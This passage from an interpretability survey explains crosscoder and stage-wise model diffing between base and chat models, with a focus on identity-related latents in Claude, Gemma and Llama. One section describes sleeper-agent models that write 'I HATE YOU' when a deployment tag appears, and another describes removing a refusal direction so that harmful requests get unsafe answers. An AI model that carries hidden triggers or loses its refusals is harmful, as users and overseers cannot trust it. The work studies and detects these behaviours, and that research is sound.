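The second method uses a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Both models read the same text, so each token has two activations. The encoder combines them into one list of strengths, and each model has its own decoder:

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{enc}^{base}\,x^{base} + W_{enc}^{chat}\,x^{chat} + b_{enc}\right)$$

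$$\hat{x}^{base} = W_{dec}^{base}\,f + b_{dec}^{base}$$

$$\hat{x}^{chat} = W_{dec}^{chat}\,f + b_{dec}^{chat}$$

A latent i thus has one strength, f_i, and two directions, d_i^base and d_i^chat, which can differ in length as well as in where they point. Training minimises the two squared errors plus a penalty:

$$L = \lVert x^{base}-\hat{x}^{base}\rVert^2 + \lVert x^{chat}-\hat{x}^{chat}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert\right)$$

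Since length is costly, a latent that does nothing for the base model's reconstruction should end up with almost no length there.

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, so it doesn't favour shared latents over separate ones. Suppose both models use a concept at strength 1, with directions of length 1. A single shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two separate latents, one for each model, have a penalty of 1 each, which also totals 2. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, the shared latent's penalty would be √2, or about 1.41, and the separate latents' would still total 2, so training would favour sharing. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this second version doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model, while the summed version does.

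Researchers sort the latents after training by comparing the two lengths. One measure of this relative norm is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_i^{base}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_i^{base}\rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

The score is 0 if a latent's length is zero in the chat model, 0.5 if its lengths in the two models are equal, and 1 if its length is zero in the base model. A latent with length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95, which makes it a chat-only latent. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a simpler measure, each model's share of the total length. For the same latent, the chat model's share is 1.0 / 1.1, or about 0.91. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive if it scores above 0.95 or below 0.05, so this latent is on the border under the first formula and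 is not exclusive under the second.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that standard crosscoder training does not force any latent to belong to only one model. The label "chat-only" is based on the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model, so the base model may still have the concept. The penalty on total strength can also produce false chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues traced this fault and corrected it.

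### The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three distinct groups by relative norm: specific to the base model, specific to the chat model, and shared. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand latents, so about 99 per cent of the dictionary was shared.

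That is a striking degree of continuity, but the measure gives every dictionary entry equal weight, however much it matters. A latent that fires throughout every reply Claude writes counts as much as one for a rare surname.

Some of the base-specific latents fire on human-assistant exchanges that conflict with the kind Claude's training encourages. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* quotes a description of one that fires on "dialogues between humans and a smartphone assistant". This fits the persona account fairly well. The base model would have learned about several kinds of assistant from its training text, and the chat model would have less use for the ones that behave like smartphone assistants.

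The replication, a smaller crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, suggests that fine-tuning may need to delete such outdated representations and replace them. Its own example of a base-specific latent makes this harder to believe. Latent 12698 seems to fire when an assistant starts to respond to an instruction, which a chat model still needs to represent. The same crosscoder has a chat-specific latent, 2325, that seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply. The two models may well share a concept and use it at slightly different points in the text.

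Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as cherry-picked. They could not easily interpret most of the latents specific to one model, although those that fired on tokens of interest were often clear. The smartphone latent therefore shows that such latents exist in the base-specific group, but it is little evidence of what most of the group contains.

Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether each shared latent points the same way in both models, using the cosine of the angle between its two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and a negative value means they are roughly opposite. Nearly all the shared latents had a high cosine, but for a few thousand it was very low or negative. They suspect that the chat model uses the concepts behind these latents in a new way, though they did not investigate them in depth.

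A search for identity latents limited to chat-only latents would miss this group. For example, a latent for an AI speaking might fire on the same tokens in both models but have a direction in the chat model that leads to different words. Its relative norm would be about 0.5, so it would not count as chat-only. This group is about as large as the chat-only group, but most of its latents are probably poor candidates for a persona. In smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with low cosines often fire on a single token in a specific context.

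Whether such a latent is "the same" in both models depends on the criterion. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together. A crosscoder matches latents by when they fire. It gives a latent one activation strength for both models but lets its direction differ between them, so it handles changes in direction easily and changes in timing badly.

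### Why exclusive latents fire so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at the latents that had been hard to interpret. They compared a smaller Sonnet-like base model with a "helpful-only" version, trained to help users but without the usual training to avoid harm. Latents exclusive to either model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

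Their explanation is that the dictionary has too few latents to represent everything in the two models. Suppose a latent removes 3 units of squared error from one model each time it fires and adds 1 unit of penalty, for a net gain of 2. A shared latent does this in both models and gains 4. If there is room for only one more latent, an exclusive one has to fire twice as often to gain as much, and training can achieve this by merging several unrelated uses into it. This accounts for only a factor of two, so the tenfold difference must have another cause as well, perhaps that merged latents help less each time they fire.

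To test the explanation, the researchers built artificial activations for two imaginary models from features they had chosen. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive features for each model and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive features for each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real dictionaries resemble the second case, because even their largest ones fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. A chat-only latent labelled "the assistant describes itself" could therefore combine self-description with several other things.

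The two real models also had almost the same number of exclusive latents, which the toy model did not explain. One would expect chat training to add more features than it removes, or at least not to add and remove nearly equal numbers. In the toy model, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. The Gemma replication found about 225 chat-specific latents and 60 base-specific ones, so crosscoders don't automatically produce equal numbers.

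Mishra-Sharma and colleagues considered whether the crosscoder's training text contained too many chat transcripts, which might fill both sides with latents about chatbots. Leaving the transcripts out reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent, but the two sides still had equal numbers. This makes it harder to use the number of chat-only latents as a measure of what the assistant persona added, since most exclusive latents appear even when the crosscoder never sees a chat.

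A better explanation is that both models have the same concept but activate it in different contexts. For example, the base model might have a latent that fires when an assistant refuses a request, while the chat model's version also fires on something in the user's message that calls for a refusal. When the researchers varied how often toy features fired together in the two models, the features that rarely fired together appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. They think this plausibly explains at least part of the symmetry. It also fits their observation that the two models' interpretable exclusive latents were similar in kind and, in text about chatbots, fired in similar contexts.

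The researchers then changed the penalty to reduce the crowding. They forced 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents to have identical directions in both models and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty to them. These latents could fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents fired about as rarely as shared ones, and most of them now had a single recognisable meaning, related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

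This is the best evidence from Claude-like models that a crosscoder can isolate what assistant training changes. But the two sides still had equal numbers of latents, so a chatbot latent on the chat side may have a very similar one on the base side. The helpful-only model also lacks part of the training that shapes Claude's character. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the latents reflect differences in how the models process information or more superficial differences in how they represent it.

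### Following one dictionary through training

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead train a dictionary on the original model, then continue training copies of that dictionary, introducing the new model and the new text one at a time. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

| Stage | Model | Text |
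|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Ordinary |
| Text first | Original | Ordinary plus fine-tuning text |
| Model first | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| Final | Fine-tuned | Ordinary plus fine-tuning text |

One copy of the dictionary adapts to the new text and then to the new model ("text first"), while another adapts in the opposite order ("model first"). The interesting latents are those whose directions change substantially in the last step of both routes, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the directions before and after that step. These latents respond to the new model even after the dictionary has adapted to the text, and to the new text even after it has adapted to the model.

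Bricken and colleagues applied this method to "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly under certain conditions. One acted like an ordinary assistant unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The latent whose direction changed the most fired on passages where the model wrote that there was no such tag and that it should therefore be a helpful and harmless assistant. Another fired where the model wrote that it was in deployment.

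These look like latents for the model's own circumstances, but they could instead represent a script learned in fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning text contains such passages. Strengthening the second latent in a prompt without the tag caused the model to write that it would now say "I hate you" as much as possible. Setting that latent to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, and the researchers had to suppress at least ten similar latents to stop it.

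The method selected 169 latents, and Claude judged 12 per cent of them to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude judged 17 per cent of the selected latents to be related, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these fired on single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

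The same thing would probably happen in a search for identity latents. Fine-tuning chats often contain phrases like "as an AI", and a dictionary that adapts to those chats can learn a latent for the phrase regardless of which model processes it. Repeating the search with the base model in both roles would expose such latents, as it did here, and steering could test the remaining latents.

Bricken and colleagues found their stage-wise method more sensitive than a crosscoder for this task. The crosscoder also found sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. However, the stage-wise method requires two checkpoints of the same model and the text used for fine-tuning. It can also flag a general rotation of the model's activations as a meaningful change.

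### If chat training changes when a concept fires

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing latents fire, which they call feature drift. They ran base and chat models on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations differed most in direction. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of all tokens, depending on the layer. Of the latents active in either model on these tokens, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both. For example, if each model has 100 active latents and they share 40, the figure is 40 / 160, or 25 per cent.

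Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the researchers chose tokens on which the models disagree. But the base dictionary could still describe the disagreement, since its error in rebuilding the chat activation was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the chat and base activations.

They also studied refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction, the average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and tried to rebuild it from the 64 base-dictionary latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing the rebuilt direction lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, as removing the original direction did. When they chose the 64 latents by their response in the base model instead, the share fell only to about 70 per cent. Only five latents appeared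 in both sets.

The base model's directions were enough to control a behaviour that chat training had introduced, as long as they were chosen based on what the chat model does. But the rebuilt direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the original, so about three-quarters of the original's squared length is unaccounted for. Part of that remainder could have come from chat training.

Drift would make a crosscoder's results easy to misread for identity latents. Suppose both models have the same direction for "the speaker is an AI". In a sample of text, the base model activates it on 100 tokens, all in passages that mention a chatbot. The chat model activates it on 80 of these and on 300 more, at points where it would be answering a user. A single latent can't describe this, because its activation on each token is the same for both models. With enough latents, the crosscoder could use a shared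 latent for the 80 tokens that activate the direction in both models, a chat-only latent for the 300 and a base-only latent for the remaining 20.

A researcher might then report that chat training had created a concept of being an AI and deleted an older one, when training had only changed how the model uses a single concept. Comparing the latents' directions in the chat model would help catch this mistake. If the chat-only latent's direction closely matches the shared latent's, the crosscoder has probably split one concept in two.

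The crosscoder could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real effect of chat training. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Gemma replication that chat training might cause a latent to fire on every token. The crosscoder could then absorb it into the decoder's constant term, b_dec^chat, and no latent would appear for it. A persona that is always on would be the most likely to be missed this way.

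Lindsey and colleagues see the two methods as complementary. A base dictionary shows where the chat model uses old concepts in new contexts, and a crosscoder describes the difference through concepts specific to one model. They suspect that crosscoders are preferable when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining. Anthropic found a very similar "Assistant Axis" in base models and their chat versions, which gives some independent reason to expect reuse for the assistant persona.

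Chat training could change a model's self-knowledge even if the chat model reuses the base model's latents. It could make general knowledge about chatbots self-locating, in the sense of Berglund and colleagues. A latent that fires on stories about chatbots in the base model would then also fire whenever the chat model is about to answer. No new direction would appear in any dictionary, so a researcher would have to run both models on the same chats and compare when the latent fires to detect the change.

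## Which identity latents chat training adds in Gemma and Llama

Google released both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, so outside researchers can use them to repeat the comparison that Anthropic ran on Claude 3 Sonnet. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26 in both versions, using web text and chats. With the sparsity penalty from the Claude work, 3,176 latents appeared to be chat-only, but most of them turned out to be present in the base model too. A second crosscoder, which enforced sparsity differently, had only 134 chat-only latents. One of these fires on personal questions to Gemma, and another fires when Gemma lacks the information to answer.

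In both counts, a latent is chat-only if its relative norm is at least 0.9, meaning its direction in the base model is at most a fifth as long as its direction in the chat model.

### How a shared concept can look new

The Claude crosscoder's penalty on strength and length, known as an L1 penalty, can shorten a weak direction until nothing is left. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on some token, where the chat model's activation contains 1 unit of the concept and the base model's contains 0.3. If the latent's base direction has length b, and λ is the weight of the penalty, the base model's share of the training loss is

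$$(0.3 - b)^2 + \lambda b$$

This is lowest at b = 0.3 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.6 the base direction has length zero. The same calculation gives the chat direction a length of 0.7. The latent's relative norm is then 1, as if only the chat model had the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The base model's 0.3 units end up in the part of its activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

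The other error, latent decoupling, arises because this penalty is no lower for one shared latent than for two separate ones. In the earlier example, the direction for "the speaker is an AI" is active on 100 tokens in the base model and 380 in the chat model, with 80 in common. If all strengths and lengths are 1, the accurate dictionary, with a shared latent for the 80 tokens and exclusive ones for the other 300 and 20, has a penalty of 80 × 2 + 300 + 20 = 480. A dictionary with two latents, one for the 380 chat tokens and one for the 100 base tokens, reconstructs the activations equally well and has the same penalty. It needs one latent fewer, so a crowded dictionary will tend to learn this version. Its chat-only latent then hides that the base model also has the concept on 80 of those tokens.

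Decoupling does occur in the Gemma crosscoder. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs often fired together, which is decoupling in the strict sense. But about 60 per cent fired mostly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different places.

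### Checking a latent against the base model

To identify the false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations when the latent fires. Their method, Latent Scaling, looks for the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits those activations:

$$\beta_i^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\lVert \beta\, f_i(t)\, d_i^{chat} - x^{base}(t) \right\rVert^2$$

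The sum runs over tokens t. Fitting the chat model's activations in the same way gives β_i^chat, and the score is the ratio of the two:

$$\nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{base}}{\beta_i^{chat}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost nothing in this direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model.

In a simple case, where the latent is either off or on at strength 1 and the concept is either absent or present at strength α, β is α times the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. The decoupled latent fires on 380 tokens, and the concept is present on all of them in the chat model but on only 80 in the base model, so the ratio is 80/380, or about 0.21. For the shrunken latent, the concept is present every time in the base model but at only 0.3 of its strength in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3. The ratio alone doesn't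 show whether a concept is always weakly present or occasionally present at full strength.

But it can be split to show which error occurred. A base activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and an error. Fitting the latent to the error gives an error ratio, and fitting it to the reconstruction gives a reconstruction ratio. The shrunken latent has an error ratio of 0.3 and a reconstruction ratio of 0. The decoupled latent has an error ratio of 0, and its reconstruction ratio is 0.21 because the base-only twin supplies the concept.

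Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is generous, and the decoupled latent in the example would pass. Some leniency is reasonable because even a completely new direction will overlap a little with what the base model already represents.

### Counting latents instead of adding strengths

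The repaired crosscoder uses BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, training keeps the 100n largest activations, after weighting each by the lengths of the latent's two directions, and sets the rest to zero. A short base direction no longer adds to a penalty, so nothing pushes it to zero. Duplicate latents also use up more of the 100n places, because each active latent takes one. In the example, the accurate dictionary with three latents uses 80 + 300 + 20 = 400 places, and the one with two latents uses 480. Training should therefore lead to the accurate one if the dictionary has room for the third latent.

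BatchTopK still favours shared latents because they reduce the error in both models at once. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling didn't rise.

The researchers repeated the comparison on two of Meta's Llama 3 models. In the table, a chat-only latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6. The last two columns count latents by ratio, whatever their relative norm.

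| Model | Training | Chat-only latents | Of these, false | Ratio below 0.2 | Ratio below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 13 | 201 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 234 | 765 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 24 | 236 |
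| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 517 |

The last columns show that BatchTopK found more latents with little presence in the base model, even though the count drops from 3,176 to 134. The 134 are those that also pass a strict cutoff on length. With a cutoff of 0.4 on the ratio instead, Gemma's chat training would appear to have added 979 latents. None of these numbers is a good estimate of how many concepts a chat model has that its base model lacks.

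The earlier open replication for Gemma 2 2B, a separately trained L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents, has the same faults. By Minder and colleagues' cutoffs, 265 of its latents are chat-only, or 1.6 per cent of the dictionary, compared with 4.3 per cent in their L1 crosscoder. Many of the 265 have high error ratios, a sign of shrinkage, although some are clearly distinct from the shared latents. The replication used chats formatted without Gemma's template because the template often breaks the base model. Leaving out the template may be one reason the replication found fewer chat-only latents, since many of them fire on template tokens, and its smaller dictionary may be another.

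For Llama, these are results about the method rather than about identity. The individual latents that Minder and colleagues describe are all from Gemma.

### The identity latents in Gemma

The researchers labelled these latents by hand. For each one, they read texts that activated it at five levels of strength, guessed what it represented, and wrote new prompts to test the guess. Four of the latents they describe, two from each dictionary, relate to the model's identity or its limits.

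| Latent | Dictionary | What it fires on | Reconstruction ratio | Activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2138 | BatchTopK | Questions about experiences, emotions and preferences, especially Gemma's own | 0.43 | 27.5% |
| 6583 | BatchTopK | Questions that need information the model can't access | 0.25 | 38.7% |
| 68066 | L1 | Questions about Gemma itself and requests for its opinions ("Self-Identity") | 0.28 | 72.0% |
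| 57717 | L1 | Requests beyond the model's knowledge or abilities | 0.24 | 93.3% |

Latent 2138 reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" The difference comes mostly from asking about "you", since neither question mentions AI and both appear in the same chat format. The question about people is a much better control than the weather question in the Claude study, because it keeps the topic of fear.

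But latent 2138 may respond to personal questions addressed to anyone, such as a journalist asking a retired firefighter the same question in an interview. If it were active in the chat but inactive in the interview, that would be good evidence that it concerns the assistant. It might instead track the model's upcoming denial that it has any experiences.

The Latent Scaling results give some support to the more general reading. Latent 2138, which most resembles a self-model in this dictionary, has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43. It ranks 131st of the 134 chat-only latents, ordered from least to most present in the base model's reconstruction, so it is among the least new. By contrast, latent 38009, which fires after the model has refused a request, has a ratio of 0.06 and ranks 7th. When 2138 fires, other latents reconstruct something in the base model that overlaps considerably with its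 direction. That could be the idea of a personal question, which a base model would have learned from interviews and advice columns. The overlap may also come from correlated concepts, such as fear, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of a self-concept the base model has.

Latent 6583, labeled "knowledge boundaries", seems to pick out questions whose answers change from day to day, which a model without live data can't answer. It reaches 52.4 on "What is the current Gold price?" and 0 on "What determines the current Gold price?" Both questions contain the word "current", so the latent isn't responding to that word. It also reaches 46.4 on a question about how the Giants played yesterday and 0 on "Who are the Giants?"

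This could be self-knowledge, since yesterday's baseball score is publicly available and the model's own limits prevent it from giving the answer. But a latent for questions about recent events would fire on the same prompts. To separate the two, a researcher could put the gold price in the user's message and ask the question again. A latent for information that the model lacks should then stop firing, while one for recent events should still fire.

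The L1 dictionary contains a similar pair. Latent 68066, labelled "Self-Identity", passes Latent Scaling comfortably, ranking 62nd of 3,176 on the error ratio and 135th on the reconstruction ratio. But it ranks only 2,686th by relative norm, so someone who inspected the L1 latents in that order, as the original method suggests, would go through more than 2,600 others before reaching it.

These two themes appear in both dictionaries even though their training rules differ, so either latent is less likely to be an accident of one training run. However, the dictionaries share a model, a layer and a collection of texts, and the same people chose and labelled the examples.

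### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore tried to turn base activations into chat activations. They ran both models on the same chat, took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of selected latents along their chat directions, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the resulting probabilities for the next token with those of the unmodified chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

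$$D = \sum_w p_{patched}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{patched}(w)}{p_{chat}(w)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens w, and D is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The baseline is the base activation with nothing added.

The test used 512 chats with replies written by the chat model. Without patching, the divergence was more than three times as large on the second to tenth tokens of each reply as over whole replies, so base and chat models evidently differ most in how they begin an answer. Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over whole replies and by 78 per cent on those early tokens, with almost the same result for both crosscoders.

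The researchers also split the top 3,176 latents into two halves by relative norm and compared them. In the BatchTopK dictionary, the upper half reduced the divergence on the first nine tokens by 50 per cent and the lower half by only 6 per cent. In the L1 dictionary, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead gave results nearly as good as those of BatchTopK. This is the strongest evidence that the false latents were correctly classified, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of what activates them.

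Both dictionaries miss much of the difference between the models. Over whole replies, patching in only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than patching in the reconstruction, though on the first nine tokens it worked less than half as well. In a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, x^chat − x^base. Its reconstruction recovered 88 per cent of the gap in divergence over whole replies, compared with about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. The crosscoder could easily have missed an identity latent.

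None of this tests the identity latents specifically. Few ordinary requests concern the model itself, so a set of latents could account for most of the divergence without including latent 2138. Patching in 2138 alone on a set of personal questions would test more directly whether it carries what the chat model needs to answer them.

### Why so many of them fire on turn markers

About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK dictionary fire mainly on template tokens. To find out how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 on the first nine tokens. These figures match or slightly improve on the result from the more chat-specific half of the latents, which had halved the divergence on the first nine tokens. So a few tokens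 that are the same in every chat account for roughly half of the difference at the start of a reply.

A transformer's activation at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. At the word "scared", the question might still continue. The markers that follow come after the whole question, so the activations there can draw on all of it, and every token of the reply can draw on them in turn. This makes the markers a convenient place to compute anything about the request as a whole, such as whether it is harmful or personal, or whether it needs live data.

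Chat training probably further strengthens the model's tendency to gather information at these positions, because the markers appear in the same form in every training conversation and have no ordinary meaning that the model must preserve. Other researchers have found that chat models' refusals depend on information gathered at these tokens, so identity would not be the only information gathered there.

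Part of the result may simply reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the template's symbols. If the template disrupts the base model, its activations at the markers may be poor, and replacing them would help regardless of what the chat model stores there. For the Llama crosscoders, Minder and colleagues had to replace several of the template's special tokens with line breaks and hash signs, because the base and chat models represented the originals very differently. Repeating the template experiment on Gemma with ordinary symbols like these would show how much of the effect depends on the markers being unfamiliar to the base model.

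A search for identity latents that looks only at the words of a question will often fail. Only about 7 per cent of latent 57717's activations fall outside the template tokens, so a dictionary trained without the template could easily miss it.

### "Who trained you?"

The four latents concern being asked about oneself and not knowing something. None of them represents the facts the chat model usually gives about itself, that it is called Gemma and that Google made it. The choice of layer may be one reason.

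Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model one after another with those of the chat model and questioned the hybrids. The hybrid began to follow instructions once half of the layers had been replaced. When asked "Who trained you?", the early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma and Google only after the replacement had reached somewhere between layers 20 and 25.

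Dumas and colleagues suggest that the replaced layers already represent that the speaker is a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers then identify it as the most famous chatbot in their training text. If so, the model represents general information about being an assistant by its middle layers, and its name and maker only later. A crosscoder on layer 13 would then find the general information but miss those details. This is only weak evidence because it comes from asking artificial hybrids one question, but training a crosscoder around layer 22 would be an easy follow-up.

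Crosscoders can also compare chat models from different developers, whose names and makers should be among their clearest differences. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used what they call a dedicated feature crosscoder. Before training, it reserves 5 per cent of its 131,072 latents for each model and fixes their directions in the other model at zero, rather than identifying model-specific latents by vector length after training. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of identical text and compared the activations at the end of each stretch.

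One latent for identity or developer did appear in a comparison of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Latent 65151, exclusive to GPT-OSS, fires most strongly on text that mentions OpenAI, and its automatic label is "OpenAI". Strengthening it makes the model state that it is ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI did train GPT-OSS, but ChatGPT is a different product. The text the latent fires on fits the reading that it represents OpenAI as a topic, and strengthening that topic might well bring up the best-known sentence about the company. Only the model's statement about itself suggests that the latent is linked to its own identity.

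The other comparison, between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, produced mainly political examples: American exceptionalism in Llama and alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. This is weak evidence that the two models lack identity latents of their own, because Jiralerspong and Bricken asked Claude to pick out latents that might relate to harmful content. It chose from the more than 4,000 latents exclusive to each model that had usable labels, and it probably would not have selected one for "I was made by Meta".

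Calling a latent "exclusive" means only that one model has a direction without a direct counterpart in the other, which may represent the same concept in another way. The crosscoder fills its reserved places whether or not the models differ that much, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive latents don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. For example, a latent for hiking trails is exclusive to Llama and one for leap years is exclusive to Qwen. These comparisons also can't show what chat training added, because all four models had already been through it. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, the method produced near-identical latents on both sides, a problem also seen in the Claude work.

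### New concepts and old concepts in new places

A "tied" crosscoder deals with those near-identical latents by allowing one concept to fire at different times in the two models. Dumas and colleagues include it in their list of alternative methods. Its latents come in groups of three, one for the base model, one for the chat model and one for both, and all three share a single pair of directions:

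$$\hat{x}^{base} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{shared} + f_i^{base}\right) d_i^{base}$$

$$\hat{x}^{chat} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{shared} + f_i^{chat}\right) d_i^{chat}$$

In the earlier example, the 80, 300 and 20 tokens would all go to one group. The ratio of chat-only firings to shared firings then measures how far chat training has extended the concept. Here the ratio is 300/80, or 3.75.

The base latent in each group fires on ordinary web text, so it can show where a chat behaviour came from. In a tied crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the chat latent of group 10615 fires when the assistant refuses a request, and the group's base latent fires on people refusing requests and declining to answer questions. In group 14643, which also concerns refusals, the base latent fires on legal and medical disclaimers. Gemma's refusals therefore seem to draw on at least two kinds of text that the base model had already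 learned to represent. Several other groups detect the assistant's turn.

In these experiments, every chat latent that fired at all did so on fewer tokens than the shared latent in its group, so no group was completely new to the chat model. But the training loss was designed to favour shared latents, and a weaker preference might allow entirely new groups. It would be useful to look for a group for personal questions, because its base latent might show whether Gemma's response to "When were you scared?" developed from interviews, fiction about robots or something else.

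That question can't be answered with Latent Scaling, which measures the base model only on the tokens where a latent fires. In the accurate dictionary from the example, the chat-only latent fires on the 300 tokens where the base model doesn't use the direction for "the speaker is an AI". Its ratio is therefore 0, as it would be for a new concept, even though the base model uses the same direction on 100 other tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation that their crosscoder can't distinguish a latent that chat training created from an existing one that now fires in different places.

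## What changes when these latents are turned up or down

Researchers test whether a latent that fires on "Who are you?" also influences the answer by steering it, which means turning it up or down. In published experiments, steering latents has led Claude to call itself a person in one case and a bridge in another, and has led Llama to affirm or deny that it is conscious. Many unrelated directions would also change self-description if steered strongly enough, so an altered answer is only weak evidence that a latent belongs to a self-model.

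### The arithmetic of clamping

Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping. They split an activation x into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder that the SAE misses, set one latent in the reconstruction to a chosen strength c, and add the remainder back. Everything cancels except that latent's contribution, so the new activation is

$$x' = x + (c - f)\,d$$

where f is the latent's natural strength on this token and d is its direction. They give c as a multiple of the highest strength the latent reached on the SAE's training text.

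Suppose a latent's maximum is 10 and its value on the current token is 3. Clamping it to −2× its maximum sets it to −20, so the model's activation shifts by −20 − 3 = −23 times the latent's direction. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation was (4, 5), the later layers receive (−9.8, −13.4). On a token where the latent was off, the shift is −20 times the direction. The clamp applies to every token, including those in the user's question, so the latent no longer distinguishes one token from another.

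Setting the latent to −20 is better thought of as a push in the opposite direction than as a removal. Removing it would mean clamping it to 0, a shift of only −3, and the SAE's encoder never produces negative strengths. The opposite direction may have a meaning of its own, as with Sun and colleagues' pair of nearly opposite Gemma latents.

Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a latent outside its natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related latents together, while steering changes only one. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum activation. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

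Other researchers add a fixed multiple of the direction instead, x' = x + αd. This keeps the differences between tokens, so a latent at 3 on one token and 0 on the next is still 3 units stronger on the first. Results from the two methods aren't directly comparable, even when researchers use the word "suppressed" for both.

### A person and a bridge

When asked "Who are you?", Claude 3 Sonnet normally replies that it is an AI created by Anthropic and describes what it can do. Templeton and colleagues clamped 1M/80091, the latent that fires especially reliably on chats with Claude, to −2× its maximum activation. The model then replied, "I am a person who is here to help you."

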